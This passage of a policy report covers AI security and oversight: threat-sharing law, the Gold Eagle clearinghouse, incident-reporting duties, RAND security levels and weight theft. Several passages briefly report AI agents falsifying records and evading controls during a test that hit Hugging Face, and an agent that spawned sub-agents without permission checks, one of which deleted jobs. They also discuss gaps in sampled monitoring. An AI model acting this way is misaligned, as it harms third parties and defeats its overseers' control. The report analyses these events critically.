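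Congress then let the law expire at the end of September 2025, an unintended test of how much the protections mattered, and has since renewed it only for short periods. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression and the temporary renewals covered much of the period. Still, it fits the example above. Established members already know what they gain from one another, whereas a newcomer's lawyers see mainly the risk, and most AI developers are new to this kind of sharing.

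The current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on officials pressuring social media companies over what users post. AI companies also depend on the result, although the dispute is unrelated to AI.

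Daniel would like Congress to renew the law unchanged for a few years and use the time to update it. Daniel thinks its definitions already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but should explicitly include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Its job is to find and confirm software flaws, coordinate searches for them to avoid duplicate work, decide which need fixing first, and help distribute the fixes. Participation is voluntary.

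Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* dates the announcement to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, although officials said the clearinghouse was already operating. Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, CERT/CC's existing online system. Software removes duplicates and helps check and rank the reports. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a team of government and industry engineers then works on the fixes. The administration also planned to use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for more flaws.

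Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Officials also did not name the companies taking part, and the White House (2026) referred only to open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. SC Media reported that Anthropic was likely to join, having promised federal officials early access to its threat intelligence.

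The clearinghouse's achievements are hard to judge. At the launch, the White House announced that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but didn't say how many had been received or repaired. A month later, experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026) said its value was still unclear. In September, CISA was moving to a more automated version of the reporting system (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). This should help with the volume of reports, but it isn't evidence that anyone is fixing flaws faster.

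Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wanted the government to record a baseline in August so that people could later judge whether Gold Eagle had helped. A monthly count of flaws received, confirmed and fixed, with the typical time between steps, would make that comparison possible without revealing to attackers where the flaws are.

Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts, and warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. The administration built Gold Eagle from existing resources, which makes a shortage likely. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another firm, Corridor, questioned whether Gold Eagle was needed, since companies were already doing the work and Congress had given CISA the government's part. Several industry projects had started in the preceding months, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and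 Athena from the software security firm Chainguard. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements such efforts, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Government has one advantage over these projects because its intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, thought officials had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it, even though Chainguard runs a rival project. For example, a water company with three urgent updates to install and only one technician would benefit from knowing which flaw attackers are likely to use first.

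Putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, which the administration had to assemble in weeks, makes this harder. The department had a reason to be involved early, because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But the clearinghouse needs researchers and software makers, and Moussouris pointed out that they have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither.

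A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for attackers. In November, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, took some of its systems offline after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). Nothing links the incident to Gold Eagle, whose reports go through Carnegie Mellon's system, but it could still make companies more hesitant to report flaws.

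Banks also worry that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, a risk that a cybersecurity lawyer warned of in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The 2015 law protects the act of sharing, but a customer who later suffers a loss may still ask why the bank had not fixed a flaw it knew about. A senior White House official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Five months later, participants' protection still depends on temporary extensions of the law.

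### More flaws than anyone can fix

After companies share the flaws they find, someone still has to fix the software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found, many of them through Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of these 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix.

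Glasswing had been running for about seven months, so maintainers had completed the 217 fixes at an average of about 31 a month. At that rate, they would need another 13 years to fix the rest. The actual time is probably shorter, because many reports were recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But at anything close to this rate, a model that found twice as many flaws would mainly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

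Finding a flaw now takes little effort, and a model can do much of the work. The maintainer, often a volunteer, must still understand the report, change the code and make sure that the change doesn't break other programs that rely on it. The hospitals and factories that use the software must then install the new version, and some can't do so without stopping a machine. The ledger doesn't cover installation, so a flaw marked as fixed may still be present on thousands of computers.

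Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant found in March that fixes arrived an average of seven days after attacks began. A warning sent widely before a fix exists may therefore help attackers more than defenders.

When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Companies can use the credits to write fixes as well as find flaws, but volunteers still have to review the fixes. More money for maintainers would probably do more good now than more searching. Whoever finds a flaw could also send a tested fix with the report. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", which makes sense if most flaws will stay unrepaired for months whatever anyone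 does.

### What AI companies tell one another

Developers also need to warn their rivals about threats to the models themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to do this. The agreement covers weaknesses that could undermine a model's safety or security, attempts to gain access to models or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

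This is a reciprocal club like the one in the numerical example, and its members are large enough to have useful information to share. Outsiders can't easily judge how much they exchange, because the information is confidential. The agreement also doesn't commit companies outside the forum, such as xAI at the time or the leading Chinese developers. If OpenAI and Google both block an attacker, the attacker can move to a model whose developer never received the warning.

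In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese companies' attempts at distillation, but were withholding some of it because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Competition authorities have reason to be suspicious when rivals meet in private, since companies that discuss which customers are dangerous could start discussing which ones to refuse. Daniel's proposal to name distillation in the 2015 law would give companies a clearer limit on what they can share.

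Many security specialists think this kind of cooperation deserves more effort. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Together, the leaders ranked sharing information and incidents second for importance, behind a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by other states, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for the security company Irregular, which disclosed that some of the recommendations could bring it business but did not list information sharing among them.

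The agenda covers more than the forum's agreement. Gekker and colleagues want dedicated channels between developers, government and the rest of industry for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI against other targets. They also want governments to share classified intelligence with developers. Most current proposals have companies report to officials, but a developer that knew which foreign agency was trying to steal its model could defend it better.

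Organisations that share information about flaws need rules on who may pass it on. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol. A red label restricts a message to the people who receive it, amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it within the wider community, and clear lets them share it with anyone. An AI developer might label the exact wording of a jailbreak red and the method for detecting it green. Rival developers could then protect their models without the jailbreak itself reaching hundreds of people.

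How quickly people can share information depends mostly on what they have agreed beforehand. The specialists ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness, ahead of information sharing. Such a plan might list whom to call at each company, who can approve a warning at night and what the warning may contain. But a fast way to contact Hugging Face would have made no difference in June. Nobody had recognised there was something to report, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alert.

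### When the law requires a report

Companies that don't want to disclose problems share little through voluntary reporting systems. California, New York and the EU therefore require developers to report serious incidents, though the conditions are quite different in each.

| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that clearly raises that risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; reports are exempt from public records requests, with an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |
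| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Much the same events | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | An office within the state's financial regulator, which will publish annual reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities, which must protect trade secrets |

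The attack on Hugging Face, the most prominent AI accident of the year, shows how much the definitions matter. It did not kill or injure anyone, and there is no sign that it came near the $1 billion in damage that California uses to define a catastrophe. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The agents did falsify some records and evade controls, but the outside investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law required a report. Under the European code, the attack would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days.

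All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, so California's 15 days would have ended on 3 August. It told the public on 21 July, well within either limit. The delay came earlier, when the company missed warnings. A reporting law can reward poor monitoring, because a company doesn't have to report an incident it never notices. The laws would work better if developers also had a duty to monitor internal tests.

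Near misses mostly fall outside these definitions too, although people can often learn from them with little harm done. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not penalise an unintentional violation. Airlines must still report accidents. AI could similarly combine compulsory reports of serious harm with a safe harbour for reporting near misses. This should also be open to evaluators such as UK AISI, whose own tests went wrong in July, because the current duties fall only on developers.

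The FRONTIER Act, like the House draft it grew out of in June 2026, would make auditors report imminent catastrophic risks, and it sets a 72-hour deadline. This would help when a company doesn't recognise a problem or doesn't want to admit it. But the requirement would cover only dangers that auditors notice at the very largest developers, so it could not replace incident reports from the companies themselves.

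Keeping individual reports secret is easier to defend than withholding the lessons in them. California's yearly summary could reach other developers more than a year after an incident, and without the details it may not help them prevent another. The emergency office could send other developers an anonymous technical warning as soon as it understood what had happened, much as the banks' centre does.

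### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The public still knows very little about the channel, including who answers at each end, what counts as an incident and whether either side has used it.

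If AI agents from an American company escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. An early message explaining that it was an accident and how to stop the agents could prevent retaliation. The US and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation.

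AI makes such a message harder to believe. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame runaway agents, and the other side would have few ways to check. The company's logs would help, but they might also show a rival how the company's models work. The two governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, such as the internet addresses the agents were using, the time they escaped and whether the company had shut them down. The recipient could check the addresses and the time against its own records.

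A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the American and Chinese defence chiefs, and China declined. Regular test messages about minor incidents would let officials on both sides practise before they had to discuss a serious one.

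## Security inside AI companies

Every review of a frontier model assumes that the developer still controls it. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without submitting it to the NSA, hiring an auditor or reporting an incident. Gekker and colleagues warn that the thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The developer can't recall a stolen copy or install an update on it. Officials could still use earlier tests to help predict what the thief could do with the model, but they could no longer delay its release or choose who got it first.

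### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the most valuable target, because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training and needs only enough chips to run the model. They are also easier to guard than most secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, points out that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and it is difficult to move them unnoticed.

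Training methods are much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some methods. A rival who learns a method still has to pay for training, but can use the method on every later model.

Companies also have to protect their internal systems and unreleased models. An intruder might change a model instead of copying it, by poisoning its training data or altering its weights after evaluators have finished testing it. Someone with a stolen password could also use an unreleased model without accessing its weights.

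As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to announce its success. Weights have leaked, however. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had put a version of an older model online. Giving trusted partners early access carries this risk whenever they receive the weights themselves.

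### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of AI security use a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale rates a company by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The table combines the definitions, as summarised in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), with RAND's rough estimates of each attacker's resources and examples of suitable defences.

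| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | Two-step login and prompt updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Good commercial security across the whole company |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and checks on staff |
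| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | A hundred people, a year, $10 million | Isolated systems and tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, years, $1 billion | Networks with no outside connection, special hardware and guarded buildings |

Under the definitions, a company at SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, but a company at SL5, the top level, could only "plausibly" claim to stop the attackers SL5 covers.

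Attackers also have many routes to choose from. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The routes Nevo describes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* include bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants and an armed break-in. A company with excellent software security could therefore still be at SL2 if a cleaner could steal a hard drive.

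### A draft for the highest level

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of requirements for the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a set of additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI took part, although the draft notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

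The draft would put a company's research on a network with no internet connection. The weights would sit in even more restricted areas of that network, called weight enclaves, where computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical device would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, which should prevent a theft even if an attacker defeated every other defence.

The arithmetic behind that limit is simple:

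time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte a second, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second the theft would take about 23 days, and at 10 kilobytes a second more than six years. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could compress the file to perhaps a quarter of its size, so the company would need to allow for that when setting a limit on the rate of outgoing data.

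A slow connection also hinders legitimate work. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues admit this could make such training infeasible.

The draft covers development, training and internal use. A released product would need different protection, because a company can't sell a model online from a network that isn't connected to the internet. The draft is mainly about companies close to automating their own AI research, whose most valuable models may be ones they never release to customers.

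Government standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST and CAISI, was published in July 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes it as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) also included the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data centre standards rarely require enough protection outside classified sites against emanations, the stray electronic signals that a skilled spy can pick up and interpret.

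### What companies have reached

Anthropic has described its security in more detail than most companies. In May 2025 it adopted what it calls ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as a precaution ahead of more dangerous models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside analysis of the company's own 186-page document, the protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop such insiders or states.

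Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers can tell that most of the controls have some weakness, but not whether the weakness is serious.

In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Neither the ratings nor the tests behind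 them are public, but the ratings agree with what Anthropic has admitted about itself, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, writes that they took over two employee accounts in July, and links to a Tom's Hardware report that they also reached internal code and proposed a harmless change as proof. Access to code would not necessarily have given them the weights, which may have sat behind further defences, but it could still expose training methods. A team of three is also closer to the middle of RAND's scale of attackers than to the top.

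Anthropic has not committed to the level of security it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can automate AI research. The company promises ambitious research on security but says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because careful developers would fall behind careless ones. This is a fair argument against one company pausing research alone, but a weaker one against committing to stronger security, since a company also loses its lead if a state steals its best model.

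### Secure by design

RAND's levels concern theft from a handful of developers. Most organisations that build or use AI need more ordinary advice, which the British and American cyber agencies gave in November 2023 in their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the text. Its principle, "secure by design", is that the maker should build security in from the start and take responsibility for it, instead of leaving customers to add it later. The guidelines cover four stages:

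- **Design:** Work out who might attack the system and how, and weigh security when choosing a model. A hospital planning a chatbot might decide that it doesn't need access to patient records.
- **Development:** Check suppliers, keep track of every copy of the data and model, and record where they came from.
- **Deployment:** Protect the computers and the model, prepare for incidents, test security before release and make the safest settings the default.
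- **Operation:** Watch what goes into the system and how it behaves, install updates safely and share lessons with others.

In January 2025, Britain developed these ideas into a voluntary code of practice with 13 principles. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that spring and a European standard around the start of 2026. The newer texts add a fifth stage, the safe disposal of data and models that are no longer in use.

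Endorsements of the advice are easier to find than evidence that companies follow it. In a survey for the British government published in May 2024, nearly half of the businesses using AI had no security practices specific to it. Anthropic and OpenAI both contributed to the 2023 guidelines, but both still had lapses. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its data-labelling contractors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so the company lacked the monitoring during operation that is recommended in the guidelines.

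A foreign state could also still steal the weights of a company that followed all this advice, because the guidelines don't specify how strong an attacker the defences must withstand. They are most useful for blocking the easy attacks that someone like the Hacktron team would try first.

### Insiders, human and artificial

Employees don't need to break into a system to steal files they have permission to open. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year copying confidential documents on the company's AI chips and data centres. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted the material into a notes app and converted it to PDFs, which helped avoid detection. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped this, since documents are tiny compared with model weights.

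The problem extends to contractors, whom the developer has never met. About 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, used Anthropic's models during the eleven months when the bioweapon filters were off. A few of them found a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. By then, the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they took no model weights.

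AI agents, like employees, now have insider access to AI companies' systems. At Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster, and outdated instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. The company noticed because of the damage. It believed the deletion was a mistake but could not confirm this because nobody was recording those agents.

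Monitoring can miss agents even when it covers them. Anthropic's automated monitor checked only 0.2% of one large category of internal traffic, the same category in which the year's serious cyber incidents occurred. If each exchange has an independent 0.2% chance of a check, the chance of checking at least one of *k* exchanges is

1 − 0.998^*k*.

At that sampling rate, the chance of sampling at least one exchange from an incident is about 18% if the incident lasts 100 exchanges and about 86% if it lasts 1,000. The monitor would still have to recognise the problem in the exchanges it sampled. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a long campaign than a short, destructive mistake.

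The SL5 draft recognises AI models as a possible insider threat but leaves measures specific to them for a later version. Many of its defences would still help. For example, limits on outgoing data slow an AI agent as much as a human spy. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once models can automate research, controls should keep even the chief executive from misusing them. An ordinary security department would find this hard to enforce because it reports to the chief executive.

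### Why the work takes years

Some security measures, such as cancelling old passwords, take only days. The strongest ones depend on things that companies have to order, build or negotiate long before they need them.

Chip security takes the longest to improve because a developer has to influence a chip's design years before the chip goes on sale. The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that protect the model weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers generally don't design for attackers with physical access to the hardware.

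Buildings need shielding against emanations, entry chambers that admit one person at a time and separate zones for sensitive equipment, all of which cost far more to add after construction. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that the new American data centres, on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, were all exposed to espionage. Vetting staff also takes time, and in 2025 the US government took about eight months on average to process a top-secret clearance.

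Suppose a company starts all three jobs in January 2027, and suitable chips take 36 months, a building 24 and vetting eight. The first two figures are made up. The jobs run at the same time, so the company would be ready when the chips are, in January 2030. Hiring twice as many vetting staff would not change that date. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, to give its researchers time to develop new protections, would cover about 4% of those 36 months.

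The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This resembles LawAI's "radical optionality", since companies would prepare early but accept the inconvenience only when necessary. However, the models most worth stealing could exist before the defences do if the forecasts cited in the draft are right. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei has said that AI might build its successors within one or two years.

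The total cost is uncertain, partly because some of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Lost computing time could be among the largest costs. If a hypothetical $10 billion data centre lasted four years, each day it sat idle during a security investigation would waste nearly $7 million. Managers will therefore be reluctant to shut down a data centre on suspicion alone.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

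Outsiders need some information about a company's defences to judge them, but a full description would help a thief. Giving evaluators access also adds people who could be bribed and accounts that could be stolen. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so its security now depends partly on those three organisations.

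The two aims conflict less if evaluators work inside the company's own secure areas and take away only their conclusions. A METR staff member did something like this in early 2026, spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. He or she found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed, and the public learned that they existed but not how to use them. Auditors could likewise publish a rating against RAND's levels while keeping the evidence private. Governments that borrow models for testing need to protect them equally well, which Executive Order 14409 addresses in its confidentiality terms.

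### Vetting and open research

AI research has depended on people who move between countries and companies and talk freely about their work. The SL5 draft would sort staff into five tiers. For the most sensitive jobs, it would require interviews with referees, close monitoring, and restrictions after employees leave. Strict vetting could exclude many good researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top-tier AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Screening based on suspicion of certain nationalities would also miss other risks, such as a citizen with gambling debts.

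Supporters of tiers reply that few employees need the weights, so most could work under lighter rules. The draft only partly allows this, because it requires the highest tier for anyone who enters a secure zone without an escort and places every access point to the research network inside such a zone. A researcher who never works with the weights would still need the deepest vetting or an escort. The Task Force could ease this by keeping early-stage research outside the secure network, but that would expose more training methods.

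### Government help and government control

Private companies probably can't reach the top level of security alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of changes to Anthropic's policy, cites a 2024 RAND report that called protection against the strongest states "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. Only governments can run full background checks using intelligence files or tell a company which foreign agency is targeting it. IFP, an American think tank, wants the NSA and CISA to help develop better ways to check software for flaws.

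*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes pairing this help with a duty for companies to tell the government how they protect their models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Requiring more of all companies would also address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, because its rivals would bear the same costs.

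Developers have good reason to be wary of security help from the NSA, which already decides which models the government's review covers. If the NSA also vetted a company's staff and advised on its networks, any dispute over a release would be with the agency that controlled the employees' clearances. The government could reduce that pressure by providing security help through a separate office and letting employees appeal refused clearances outside the agency.

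### How much protection is worth when open models follow

The most practical objection to this effort is that rivals will soon have similar models anyway. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That month, only two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu matched the best American models at finding security bugs, though it lagged at other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*.

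Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that American agencies accused six China-based companies in September of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic now has a second model paraphrase some of Fable 5's working text to make it less useful for distillation, but calls the defence "not yet highly robust". It also expects that blocking distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

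Protecting model weights still gives defenders time, and more than the usual estimates suggest. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months between closed and open models on cyber tasks, counting from release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who steals the weights at the start of that period gets its capabilities seven to ten months before an open model matches them. If the theft is prevented, defenders could use that time to fix the flaws the model finds, provided they work faster than the maintainers in Anthropic's ledger.

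SL5 would be a poor investment for a product whose abilities will be free to download by next summer, and SL3 with good monitoring is probably enough. A model that can do AI research is different, because a thief could use it to build better models and might never fall behind again. Harjas argues that American companies should therefore stop developing more capable models until they can protect them from states. That goes further than the evidence supports, since the thief would also need enough chips to run thousands of copies, and China has far fewer of the best chips. But it makes sense to protect internal research models first, even though customers and most government reviewers never see them.

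## Whether companies and governments have kept their word

Much of what AI companies tell the public about their security, testing and internal rules is a promise. They have made such promises to governments since 2023, and some can now be checked against what the companies did. Governments have a record too, and a company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model to one has good reason to look at how officials treated the last company that disagreed with them.

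### When a promise should count

A promise should raise trust when it is specific, outsiders can check whether it was kept, and there is a penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year project on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The figure was specific, but only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it, and it faced no penalty for falling short. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up the team responsible, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share, though outsiders still can't check this.

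The consequences of breaking a promise have to be large enough to matter. If a company expected to earn $50 million by releasing a model early, in violation of its own safety framework, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would leave it $49 million ahead even if it was certain to be caught. Other consequences, such as lost customers or stricter laws, follow only if people find out and care.

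Checking a promise also takes some preparation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways an outside reviewer can do it: grade each commitment as the company wrote it, turn the commitments into a list of concrete controls, or judge how well developed the company's processes are. Grading is simplest, but two reviewers may read a vague commitment differently. As a control, "we restrict access to the weights" might become "two named people approve each request and the system keeps a log", which a reviewer can confirm in an afternoon.

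### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30), and Apple lowest, at 13% (4 of 30). The six founding and early members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

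The 16 companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across the three questions about it. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned no points on those questions.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and that a company might have good reasons not to discuss its security. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. Apple had been a signatory for only about five months when the search ended. A high score also doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, because OpenAI might have published the same documents without it.

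Because nobody arranged for the companies to report back, the low score for security is weak evidence that they left their weights unprotected and much better evidence that the commitments were badly designed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them, and suggest a public progress report after six months.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish a safety framework, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

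The twenty signatories were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and anyone can check whether a framework exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of them had not published one, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

The twelve published frameworks vary in quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best practices of all its peers would already score 54%.

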